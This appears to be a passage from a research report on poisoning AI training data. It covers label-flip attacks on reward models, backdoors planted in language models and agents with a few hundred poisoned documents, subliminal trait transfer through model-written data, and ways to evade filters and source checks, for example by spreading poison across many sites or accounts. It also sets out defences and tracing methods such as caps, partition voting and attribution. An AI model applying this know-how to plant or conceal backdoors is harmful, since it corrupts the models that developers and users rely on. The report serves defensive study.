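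Which labels are flipped can matter more than how many. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a tool that breaks a reward model's internal activity into interpretable features, and picked out the comparisons that contributed most to what it learned about safety. The table shows how a one-billion-parameter reward model scored after they flipped labels in a dataset of about 102,000 comparisons.

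| Labels flipped | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 89.39 |
| 0.5%, chosen | 83.11 | 89.11 |
| 5%, chosen | 71.76 | 91.34 |
| 5%, at random | 92.84 | 84.08 |

The chosen flips damaged safety but left the chat score intact, so a developer who tested only general quality would have missed the damage. The same tool can also help a defender. Removing the 4% of comparisons that looked worst for safety raised the safety score to 94.20, compared with 92.97 after removing 4% at random. That test used the original dataset, though, so it doesn't show whether the method would find an attacker's flips.

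Another defence limits the damage without trying to identify the attacker. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, calculate how much each comparison could affect training if someone flipped its label, then remove the comparisons with the largest potential effect. As a stress test, they flipped 30% of the labels in a set of 160,000 comparisons. When the attack targeted the most influential comparisons, removing them cut the divergence between the resulting model and a cleanly trained one from 0.155 to 0.018.

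That result is close to a best case, because the attacker flipped the same comparisons that the defence removes. Against an attack that steered the model towards a chosen target, the best version reduced divergence only to 0.118, from 0.130 with a similar method that removed nothing. The defender must also set an upper limit on the number of flips. If the limit is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it's too high, the defence discards good data. On three datasets, the regularised versions beat ordinary DPO when attackers flipped 20–30% of labels. But a dishonest minority of workers is more likely to flip 1% than 30%, and with smaller attacks the defence could do more harm than the attack itself.

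### What is lost without workers' names

None of these preference studies records which worker supplied which label, so their defences have to assess each comparison separately. A developer who copied their approach couldn't estimate a worker's error rates or retrain without that worker's labels.

Leaving out the workers can also make an attack look easier than it is. In *SAFER*, the attacker could flip the most influential 0.5% of comparisons in the whole dataset, about 510. A worker who labelled a random 1% of the dataset would see only about five of them. The attack is therefore a better model of an intruder who can edit the merged dataset than of one dishonest worker.

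Suppose a developer keeps workers' names, has several workers judge each comparison, and gives each worker 200 comparisons. Honest workers agree with the majority of the others on about 150, with a standard deviation of about six. A worker who flips the labels on 50 clear cases agrees on only about 100 and is easy to spot. A worker who flips ten agrees on about 140, and roughly one honest worker in 16 would score that low by chance. This worker may well go undetected, but has poisoned only 5% of their own labels. To poison 0.5% of the dataset this way, an attacker would need to control a tenth of the workers or a tenth of the accounts.

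### Malice and honest disagreement

A stop sign labelled "speed limit" is wrong whatever the worker's motive, but preference labels often have no correct answer to check against. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for its opinion on euthanasia, and 70% of workers prefer a response that gives an opinion while 30% prefer one that stays neutral. Dawid and Skene's method assumes that one answer is correct, so it would tend to treat the minority as error-prone and reduce their influence on other questions too.

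More data wouldn't settle a moral question on which reasonable people disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* argues that such disagreement is a special problem for crowdsourcing an AI system's values. A developer who removes every worker who disagrees with the majority gets a cleaner dataset, but has also decided whose values the chatbot will follow, perhaps without noticing.

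Some evidence can help distinguish honest dissenters from poisoners. An honest dissenter should do about as well as anyone else on factual test questions and give a similar judgement when the developer rewords the prompt. A worker planting a backdoor prefers harmful answers only when a certain word appears, which is hard to explain as a moral view. The developer can also ask workers for their reasons, or specify in the instructions which judgements are matters of policy and which are left to the worker.

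None of this identifies an attacker who labels consistently to shift the chatbot's general views. Their labels may be identical to those of a sincere worker who holds the same opinions. The developer can limit the effect without guessing anyone's motives by recording how many workers chose each answer and deciding openly how much weight to give a minority.

### Workers who answer with AI tools

Honest workers can also make the same mistakes because they use the same software. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers that they believed came from AI. Among those with over five years' experience, 60% had seen such answers, which suggests that others may have missed them. These figures don't show what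 share of answers came from AI.

The survey cites earlier studies that tried to measure how many crowd workers use language models. A 2023 study estimated that 30–40% relied on them to write text, and in a 2025 study, 34% of participants on the platform Prolific said they used language models for open-ended questions.

Detecting AI-written answers is mostly guesswork. Of the 44 researchers, 28 mentioned an AI-like writing style and 28 mentioned suspiciously fast work. Fourteen had noticed that different workers' answers were very similar, and only five had used automated detectors, which are unreliable. Six of the 44 kept the suspect answers in their data without special treatment. Velutharambath and colleagues asked only about written answers. Labels may be even harder to check, because a click has no writing style and researchers can examine only its timing and whether it agrees with other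 workers' clicks.

If a third of workers use the same chatbot and the company asks three random workers about each photograph, at least two of the three will be using it for 26% of photographs. On those, the chatbot's answer becomes the majority label. With five workers per photograph, chatbot users are still the majority for 21% of photographs. Any consistent mistake the chatbot makes will appear in the dataset as a label that several workers agreed on, and anyone who can poison the chatbot can influence the labels without an account on the platform.

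Peer prediction makes this worse. Under the scheme that subtracts agreement on different photographs, two workers who paste in the same chatbot's answers score up to 0.50, while two who examine the photographs on their own score 0.18.

*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) deals with the same problem among AI systems that answer questions. It groups systems built on the same underlying model and reduces their weights so that each group counts as about one vote. In the example with three workers, counting the two who copy each other as one restores the correct probability of 69%. But the company has to know which workers to group, and workers have little reason to admit using a chatbot if they would lose their pay. Nine of the 44 researchers had learned about AI use from the workers themselves. A company that allowed AI tools and asked workers to name the one they used would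 probably learn of more AI use, and could check their statements against shared mistakes on its test questions.

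## Which kinds of poisoning do source checks miss?

A source check can flag a contributor only if their data looks unusual or makes the model measurably worse, and many attacks do neither. The poison may be too small a part of the contribution to stand out, or the attacker may design it to pass the check. It may also come from an honest contributor who doesn't know it is there.

### How few documents a backdoor needs

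Researchers used to measure poison mainly as a share of the training data, which made large models look safe. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion tokens would have to insert 260 million tokens, which would be hard to do unnoticed.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The larger models trained on proportionally more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models and ran every combination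 three times, for a total of 72 models.

With 100 documents, the backdoor didn't work reliably in any model. With 250, it worked at every size, even though the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The same pattern held when an existing model was fine-tuned to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

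Anthropic describes the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The researchers chose to make the model output gibberish partly because they could measure this without training the model further. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

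*SilentCall* (2026) suggests that more complicated behaviour takes more poisoned examples to implant. It reports 161 runs that fine-tuned an agent, a model that carries out tasks using software tools, on different amounts of clean and poisoned data. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only from about 1,000.

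Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether such a backdoor survives later training. Theirs was meant to make an agent run an attacker's command. They poisoned only the first training stage, which used 100 billion tokens of web text, and then turned the model into an agent using clean data. With about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the tokens, a 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of test prompts. With 2,500 documents, the figure fell to 1.4%. Both figures come from single training runs and a trigger made of rare symbols. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path that could appear in a user's own request, the agent issued the command on 92.7% of prompts with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned.

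Studies differ on whether larger models are more vulnerable. In the file-path experiment, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest. Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one company over another, found that larger models lost more of the bias during later training. These results may not conflict, because the first attack depends on a trigger that clean training data rarely contains, while the second changes answers to ordinary questions. For some attacks, the poison's share of the training data still matters. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates the general damage from poison such as gibberish to its share of the training tokens.

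### What a count can detect

Suppose a company trains a language model on 1,000 websites with 10,000 documents each, and 1% of ordinary documents have some feature, such as a mention of a certain product. An honest site has about 100 of these documents on average. The number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. If an attacker adds 25 poisoned documents with the same feature to one site, its expected count rises to 125, which is about 2.5 standard deviations above the honest average.

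If the company flags every site at or above that level, it will wrongly flag about six honest sites. It will also miss the poisoned site about half the time, because the site's count is as likely to fall below 125 as above it. An attacker who puts 25 documents on each of ten sites would therefore lose about five sites. After the company deleted all eleven or so flagged sites, about 125 poisoned documents would remain, which is between the 100 that failed in the gibberish experiment and the 250 that worked.

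The table shows how the shift depends on where the poison is.

| Where the company counts | Normal count | Standard deviation | Poisoned documents | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site with 10,000 documents | 100 | 10 | 250 | 25 |
| One site with 10,000 documents | 100 | 10 | 25 | 2.5 |
| One site with 100,000 documents | 1,000 | 31 | 25 | 0.8 |
| One of 250 sites that share the poison | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
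| All 1,000 sites together | 100,000 | 315 | 250 | 0.8 |

Source checks easily catch an attacker who puts all the poisoned documents on one small site, but they miss one who puts a single document on each of 250 sites. Adding up the counts from all the sites doesn't help, because the total normally varies by more than 250 documents.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that honest sites differ only by chance, whereas a site that reviews products will mention the product far more often than a gardening site. The figures also assume that the company knows which feature to count. If it had to check 10,000 features on every site, it would make 10 million comparisons. To expect only about one false alarm, it would have to raise the threshold to about 5.2 standard deviations, and an attacker who put 50 documents on a site would then go undetected more often than not. A two-sample test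 doesn't require the company to choose a feature, but with 25 poisoned documents in 10,000, even the best possible classifier would beat guessing by only about 0.1 percentage points.

The company has a much better chance of detecting poison when the feature is rare. If only one ordinary document in a million contains a certain string of symbols, the 1,000 sites should have about ten such documents in total, and another 250 would stand out. But the company would notice them only if it looked for that string. The file-path experiment also shows that a trigger can be ordinary text, and Hu and colleagues warn that a filter would need to catch nearly all of the poison to be useful.

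### Poison fitted to the filter

Attackers can also design poison to evade a particular check. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) built attacks to evade common filters that remove training examples far from their neighbours or unusually hard for the model to fit. Poison amounting to 3% of the data raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a model judging film reviews from 12% to 29%.

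The same paper found that many older attacks, which weren't designed with filters in mind, failed when one was present. Filters therefore help against careless attackers, but testing a filter on old attacks is weak evidence of how well it would stop someone who knows how it works. For example, in an image-classification test in *Witches' Brew* (2020), an outlier filter removed 500 images, of which 248 were poisoned. Removing 500 at random would have caught 200.

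A filter is weaker still if the attacker can influence the data used to define what is normal. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) compares two ways of removing outliers from pictures of handwritten 1s and 7s. When the filter was based on what clean data actually looked like, no attack could raise the error rate above about 7%. When it was based on an estimate from data that was 30% poisoned, an attack could shift the estimate and raise the error rate to 40%.

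The same applies to checks on whole sources. If the road-sign company compares each supplier with the average of all ten instead of a trusted set, supplier 7's data affects the average it is compared with. Keeping the trusted set secret makes it harder for supplier 7 to test poison against it before submitting, though it may still learn roughly where the threshold is from repeated acceptances and rejections.

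### Splitting poison among accounts

An attacker can use Sybil accounts to split up poisoned data so that each account's contribution looks ordinary. In the counting example, an attacker with one account has to send all 250 poisoned documents through it, while an attacker with 250 accounts can send one through each. The accounts can otherwise send good data, so a company that deleted them would lose far more good data than poison.

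Extra accounts also give an attacker more influence wherever each account counts equally. In the digit experiment by Fung and colleagues, a single malicious account made the shared model misread 35.9% of 1s as 7s, while two Sybils made it misread nearly all of them. Giving more weight to contributors with more data doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can copy the same examples many times.

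The FoolsGold similarity check works less well for stored documents, because an account that sends 10,000 good articles and one poisoned one looks much like an honest account. Making accounts expensive gives more protection, but this is harder for websites because domain names are cheap.

### Traits hidden in model-written data

In all of these attacks, somebody puts harmful examples into the data. But data written by a language model can carry a trait that no single example contains. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) first described this effect, and *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer account.

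In their main experiment, the researchers instructed a small version of GPT-4.1 to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded answers in the wrong format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. Before this training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time. After training on only numbers, it did so more than 60% of the time.

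Harmful traits can spread in the same way as harmless preferences. The researchers fine-tuned another model on insecure computer code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, then had it write lists of numbers. They removed lists containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the rest gave harmful answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for models trained on numbers from harmless teachers. Solutions to school mathematics problems also carried the trait, even after the researchers removed wrong answers and anything that looked harmful. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to hack can spread this way too, though the results depend heavily on the set-up.

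Cloud and colleagues could not reliably identify the trait by inspecting the data. They read the most common outputs themselves, asked a language model to look for hints, and put the examples in a model's prompt to see whether its preferences changed. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), models passed on a preference for an animal while faithfully paraphrasing other people's text. The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to it and by 18.1 when the text contradicted it.

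Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose two models start with the same weights, and a small training step gives one of them, the teacher, a trait. If the other model then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's output on any subject, its weights also move towards the trait, except in rare cases where the two directions are exactly at right angles. The argument depends on the shared starting weights, and experiments mostly support this. Numbers written by one model passed on the preference to copies of the same model but not reliably to models with a different origin. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen model chose cats 2.0% of the time before training on numbers from an OLMo model that had been given a preference for cats, and 1.2% of the time afterwards.

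It is uncertain how often this happens outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect only when they trained a small add-on to a model, a very common method called LoRA that takes less compute than updating all of the model's weights. When they updated all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the instructions given to the model. In one test, a model named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the opening instruction used in training, but only 12.9% of the time without it, close to the 8.9% measured before training. These results come from two fairly small open models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tuned the models in the original study.

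When a company buys training data, a record of which model wrote it may be the only clue to a problem before training, because the supplier may be honest and the files may be correct and properly signed. If the record shows that the text came from a model with the same origin as the company's own, the company can test that model for unwanted behaviour or ask for data from an unrelated one. It can do neither if the record lists only "supplier 7".

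Some researchers are looking for other clues. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report that the gradients from such data correlate with the internal change that gave the teacher its trait, which may lead to a way of auditing data. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, can find a trait without knowing what it is, if they have several datasets from one teacher:

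1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset, and record how its weights change.
2. Look for a change that is nearly the same in every copy. Skills such as coding should vary from dataset to dataset, while a trait of the teacher should not.
3. Exaggerate that change in a model and read its answers. In their tests, the models began mentioning the teacher's favourite animal in reply to unrelated questions.

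The calculation always finds some shared change, even when there is no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested it only on animal preferences. The calculation also needs a provenance record, because the company must know which datasets came from the same model.

### Poison that works only alongside clean data

A company might screen a new supplier by fine-tuning a trial model on that supplier's data alone. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, show how this test can fail. They instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained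 on the mixture gave German answers to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Their explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so nothing in training links the German to the name in particular. The clean lists contain the same task without the name, which makes the name the best predictor of the German. The effect also occurred without a teacher model. An image classifier trained on 500 mislabelled digits with a white patch misread 9.8% of other digits that had the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without patches to the training data raised this to 60.5%.

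A supplier's data can therefore pass a trial on its own and still plant a backdoor once the company merges it with data from other sources. A leave-one-source-out test does train on the merged data, but accuracy tests miss a backdoor unless they include its trigger, which here is the name Michael. The company also can't rely on more clean data to dilute the poison. Keeping the number of poisoned examples low helps more, because Clarke and colleagues found that the backdoor needs a minimum number of them, however much clean data there is.

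### Capping each source's contribution

A company that can't recognise poisoned documents can still limit how much any source contributes, most simply by capping the number of documents from each one. Suppose a collection has 900 websites with 1,000 documents each and 100 with 100,000 each, and an attacker needs to insert 250 documents.

| Cap per site | Documents kept | Share of the collection kept | Sites the attacker needs |
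|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,900,000 | 100% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,900,000 | 17% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 9% | 1 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1% | 3 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 25 |

A cap tight enough to stop this attack would leave too little of the collection to be useful. The company could exempt publishers it has vetted, but then a break-in at one of them would do more damage. It should also cap the amount of text, not just the number of documents, because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker guaranteed one web page in the training data could make that page longer.

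Caps are more practical for fine-tuning, where datasets are smaller and contributors are often under contract. If each worker may write at most 200 examples, a backdoor that needs 750 takes at least four workers. Caps may also help against subliminal learning, which usually needs thousands of examples. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) attributes this to the random choices a model makes as it writes, which blur the signal in each example. For this purpose, the cap has to apply to each model that wrote the text rather than to each supplier, because ten suppliers who each send 1,000 examples from the same model together supply the 10,000 used in the owl experiment.

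### Giving each group of data one vote

Partition-based voting provides a guarantee that caps alone don't. The company divides its data into separate groups, trains one model on each and uses the answer that most models give. An attacker who poisons one group can change only one vote.

Suppose the road-sign company trains one classifier on each of its ten suppliers' photographs and shows all ten a new picture.

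| Votes the attacker changes | Stop sign | Speed limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | Stop sign |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | Stop sign |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | Speed limit |

Each changed vote takes one from the leader and can give one to the runner-up, so the gap shrinks by two. If the leader has a votes and the runner-up has b, the result is safe as long as the attacker controls no more than

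⌊(a − b − t)/2⌋

groups, where the brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With a vote of 7 to 3, that is one supplier or two, depending on the rule for ties. The company doesn't need to know who the attacker is or how the poison works. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger can't fool models trained on clean data.

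The original version, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), ignores suppliers. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), it assigns each labelled example to a group by its hash, so one poisoned photograph can affect only one vote. That works against an attacker with a few photographs, but if supplier 7 sends 1,000, the hashes will spread them across all ten groups and the guarantee fails. Narang and colleagues make the same objection to defences that assume a limit on the number of bad examples, since a malicious source can corrupt everything it sends. Grouping by supplier puts all 1,000 photographs in one group, where they can affect only one vote. Accounts that one supplier runs under different names (Sybil accounts) must also share a group, or supplier 7 can affect a vote for each name it uses.

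Splitting the data this way reduces accuracy because each model learns from only part of it. With ten suppliers who send 1,000 photographs each, every classifier trains on a tenth of the data. By the earlier 1/√n rule, its error limit is about three times as high as that of a classifier trained on everything, though voting can cancel some of the individual mistakes. Using more groups gives an attacker more votes to overcome, but it also makes each model weaker.

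How well this protects a model depends on the task. On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of their test images against more than 500 added poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs that are harder to classify, the number was nine. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantees by using each example to train several models. Large further gains may be impossible, since *Lethal Dose Conjecture* argues that, if its conjecture is right, voting with the most data-efficient models is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

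Grouping by supplier reduces accuracy most on rare signs. If only suppliers 1 and 2 photograph tram signs, the other eight classifiers are never trained on one and may outvote the two that are. The company could put several suppliers in each group so that more classifiers are trained on tram signs, but one malicious supplier could then corrupt the vote of its whole group.

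## Can the responsible contributor be found after the model misbehaves?

Suppose a car fails to stop at a junction because somebody put a yellow sticker on the stop sign and the road-sign company's classifier read it as a speed limit sign. When the company screened its suppliers, it had to look for poisoned data without knowing what the poison would do. Now it has a photograph of the sign and the classifier's wrong answer, so it can search the training data for whatever caused that error.

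Having the photograph from the junction makes the leave-one-source-out test much more useful. During screening, the test missed the backdoor because the trusted set contained no stickers. The company can now train ten classifiers, each without one supplier, and test each on the photograph. If only the classifier trained without supplier 7 recognises the stop sign, and repeated runs give the same result, the error depends on supplier 7's data. The test could still miss two suppliers who sent the same poison, because leaving out one keeps the other's data in training. With thousands of contributors or a large language model, the company needs a way to find suspects that takes less computation.

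### Setting innocent data aside

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, start with the whole training set and remove innocent data until only the poison is left. For the road-sign company, the procedure is:

1. For each training photograph, calculate how the weights in the model's last layer would change if the model had to answer "no idea", meaning equal probabilities for every type of sign.
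2. Sort the photographs into two clusters according to these changes.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model to answer "no idea" for one cluster and to keep answering correctly for everything else. The copy approximates a model that never saw that cluster.
4. Show the copy the photograph from the junction. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model was, mark the cluster as innocent and set it aside.
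5. Split the remaining photographs again, and stop when no more clusters can be set aside.

Step 4 works because training on innocent photographs pushes the model toward the right answer, which weakens the poison. In one test, the original model's average loss on the wrong answers corresponded to a probability of about 91%. Removing an innocent cluster raised this to 98%, and removing the poisoned cluster cut it to 0.1%.

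The researchers tried six types of attack on image and malware classifiers trained on up to 2.6 million examples. In every case, at least 98.4% of the examples they flagged were poisoned (the precision), and they found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples (the recall). A trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours. In one test on CIFAR-10, where 5,000 of the 50,000 photographs were poisoned, the method found about 4,945 of them and wrongly flagged about 25 clean ones. Attackers who knew about the method could lower its precision, in one case to 94.1%, but their attack then worked only 21% of the time instead of 99.8%.

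Later work found the method much less reliable on code. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned code-writing models on 80,000 clean files and, for most attacks, 20 poisoned ones that taught the model to suggest insecure code. *Poison Forensics* missed 17–89% of the poisoned files and wrongly flagged 68–330 clean ones. Gao and colleagues attribute this to disguised code not forming a separate cluster. The small share of poisoned files may also matter, since they made up about 0.025% of the data, compared with 10% in the CIFAR-10 test.

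CodeTracer has a language model describe the flaw in the bad suggestion, finds the 500 training files with the most similar code, and has the language model check each one for the same flaw. It missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. It also wrongly flagged 25–72 clean files, which is a tiny share of 80,000 but often more than the number of poisoned files. In one test it found nearly all 20 poisoned files but also flagged 40 clean ones, so about two thirds of the flagged files were clean. CodeTracer doesn't examine the model's weights, so a match doesn't show that the model learned the flaw from that file. It also doesn't show that the contributor was malicious, because honest programmers write insecure code too.

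### Scoring each example's influence

Training-data attribution gives each training example a score for its effect on a particular output. The simplest score comes from a single training step. Let g_bad be the gradient of the model's loss on the bad output, where a lower loss means that the model finds the output more likely, and let g_z be the gradient for training example z. A step on z changes the weights by −η·g_z, where η is a small number that sets the step's size. The loss on the bad output therefore changes by about

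−η · (g_bad · g_z).

Let g_bad be the gradient of the loss on the bad output, and g_z the gradient of the loss on training example z. If the dot product g_bad · g_z is positive, training on z made the bad output more likely. Suppose a model has two weights and g_bad is (2, −1). For a photograph from supplier 7 with gradient (1, −1), the product is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3, so a training step of size 0.1 on it lowers the loss on the bad output by about 0.3. For a photograph from supplier 3 with gradient (1, 2), the product is 2 − 2 = 0, so the same step barely changes that loss.

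One step doesn't show how the rest of training would have responded. Influence functions account for this with the score g_bad · H⁻¹g_z, where H is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around the final weights. Computing this score for a large network takes a lot of computation. When Shan and colleagues tried influence functions on CIFAR-10, precision and recall were below 69%, and on a set of 1.3 million images the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

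Adding up the scores of a supplier's examples gives a score for the supplier, but the total can be misleading. In this invented example, suppliers 3 and 7 each sent 1,000 photographs.

| Photographs | Average score | Total | Number among the 50 highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier 3, 1,000 ordinary | 0.02 | 20 | 0 |
| Supplier 7, 950 ordinary | −0.02 | −19 | 0 |
| Supplier 7, 50 poisoned | 0.60 | 30 | 50 |

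Supplier 7's total is only 11, so supplier 3 looks more responsible. The company would do better to also check where the highest scores come from.

Totals and averages are more useful when each example gives only a weak signal. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied models that began giving harmful answers to ordinary questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples by how closely their gradients matched those of the harmful answers. In a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model, the figure was only 60.4%, compared with 50% by chance. But suppose one source sent 100 insecure examples and another sent 100 secure ones. If the scores are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, the insecure source would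 have the higher average more than 99% of the time, even in the Qwen model.

Attribution can also start from the output. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust a model to make a generated text either more likely or less likely, then measure how the model's loss on the training data changes. The method works for groups of training data of any size, so a company could score a whole source's influence directly.

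### How far attribution works on language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, planted backdoors in three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then ranked the fine-tuning examples by their influence on the backdoored answers. With existing gradient-based methods, fewer than 10 of the top 100 examples were poisoned, on average. They argue that each example's effect is spread across billions of weights, making it too small to distinguish from noise.

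They had far more success comparing the model's internal state at the end of each prompt, along with the direction in which that state would have to change to begin the answer. In all three models, nearly all of the 100 top-ranked examples were poisoned ones. But this method measures how similarly the model handles two texts, not what would change if a training example were removed. All the poison in each test also taught the same behaviour, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a more varied set of harmful examples.

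The choice of attribution method can change which data looks responsible. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately about how to rank the training data. Agreement between methods that used different kinds was low and depended on the task. An investigator who tries several methods and reports only the one that points to supplier 7 therefore has weak evidence.

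Retraining without the suspected data is a much stronger test, but it takes a lot of computation, even in research. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU hours to check its attributions this way. The scores that take less computation are best used to choose which few sources to test by retraining.

### Finding shared wording

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) instead searches trillions of tokens of training text for passages that also appear in a model's answer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the software splits the answer into tokens and, starting from each word, uses an index of the training text to find the longest exact match. It then adjusts the ends of each match so that no word is cut in half, and drops any match that lies inside a longer one.

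A match shows that the wording was in the training data, but not that it caused the answer. If 200 newspapers printed the same sentence, the search may return all of them, and removing any one of them would probably not change the answer. A common phrase can match thousands of documents that had no effect on the answer. The search can also miss the cause. In the owl experiment, the training data consisted of numbers, so a search for "owl" would have found nothing.

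Small edits also break exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. In passages longer than 15 tokens, the new names split the match into short pieces that many files shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. Text matching is still useful when a model repeats something distinctive, such as a false claim about a company, because an investigator can read the matching documents and look up who supplied them.

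### Tracing in retrieval systems and federated learning

Some chatbots look up passages in a database before they answer, and an attacker can poison the database without changing the training data. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes a feedback button that lets users report a wrong answer and the question that produced it. According to Gao and colleagues, the tracing system then retrieves the passages most relevant to the report, judges whether each one is responsible, removes those that are, and searches again until it finds only harmless passages. They also describe the method proposed in *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), which measures each passage's influence on both the search and the answer, then uses clustering to separate poisoned passages from the rest.

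Tracing is easier when the chatbot looks up passages to answer a question, because the operator can log which ones it read and check only those. The operator can delete one passage, ask the question again and see whether the answer changes. This directly tests whether the passage caused the answer, without retraining. These methods work poorly on training data. When Gao and colleagues applied the method from *Who Taught the Lie?* to their fine-tuning files, it missed 46–94% of the poison.

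In federated learning, the server never sees the examples, so it has to trace an attack to contributors instead. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this because defences during training often fail when contributors' data differs widely or many contributors are malicious. Gao and colleagues note that such tracing typically relies on gradient information stored during training. A server that discards each round's updates to save space would have little evidence to examine.

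### From suspect photographs to a suspect supplier

Suppose a trace of the error at the junction gives the company 60 suspect photographs, and 48 of them came from supplier 7, which sent a tenth of the training data. A random selection of 60 would include about six from supplier 7. The remaining 12 suspect photographs came from several suppliers and are probably false alarms. Without the supplier column, the company could not see that most of the suspect photographs came from one supplier.

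The company should group the suspects by every field in the provenance record. If the 48 photographs had come from four suppliers, but one annotator had labelled them all, the annotator would be the better suspect. If the photographs and labels still match the digests that supplier 7 signed, the company can also rule out an intruder in its own data store. If they don't match, supplier 7 may be innocent.

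Shan and colleagues deliberately trace only the poison behind one observed error, not everything an attacker may have planted. Supplier 7 could have hidden a second backdoor that nobody has triggered yet. With the provenance record, the company can pull out the supplier's other 952 photographs, its earlier deliveries, and anything from accounts that share its bank details. It can also search for copies of the suspect photographs that arrived under other suppliers' names.

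The company then follows the lineage graph forward to every model trained on supplier 7's data, including models that other teams fine-tuned from the first one. It should also look for datasets generated by any of these models, since a model can pass on a trait to another model trained on its text, even if the text looks harmless.

### Why a trace isn't proof of guilt

Supplier 7's name on a photograph doesn't prove that supplier 7 poisoned it. A thief could have used the supplier's password or signing key. In that case, login records might show an unfamiliar computer, or all 48 photographs arriving in one night. If the supplier bought the pictures from somebody else and passed them on in good faith, the company would need the supplier's records to trace them further, and these may not exist.

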